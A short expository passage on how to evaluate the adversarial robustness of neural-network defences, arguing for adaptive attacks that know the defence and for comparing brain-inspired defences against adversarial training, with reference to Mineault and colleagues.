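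Tests of adversarial robustness should use attackers who know how the defence works and design the attack to beat it. An attack on a noisy network should average over the noise, and an attack on a chip should estimate its actual weights. Mineault and colleagues add that most studies of brain-inspired defences compare them with undefended networks. The relevant comparison is with the best existing defence, which is usually adversarial training.
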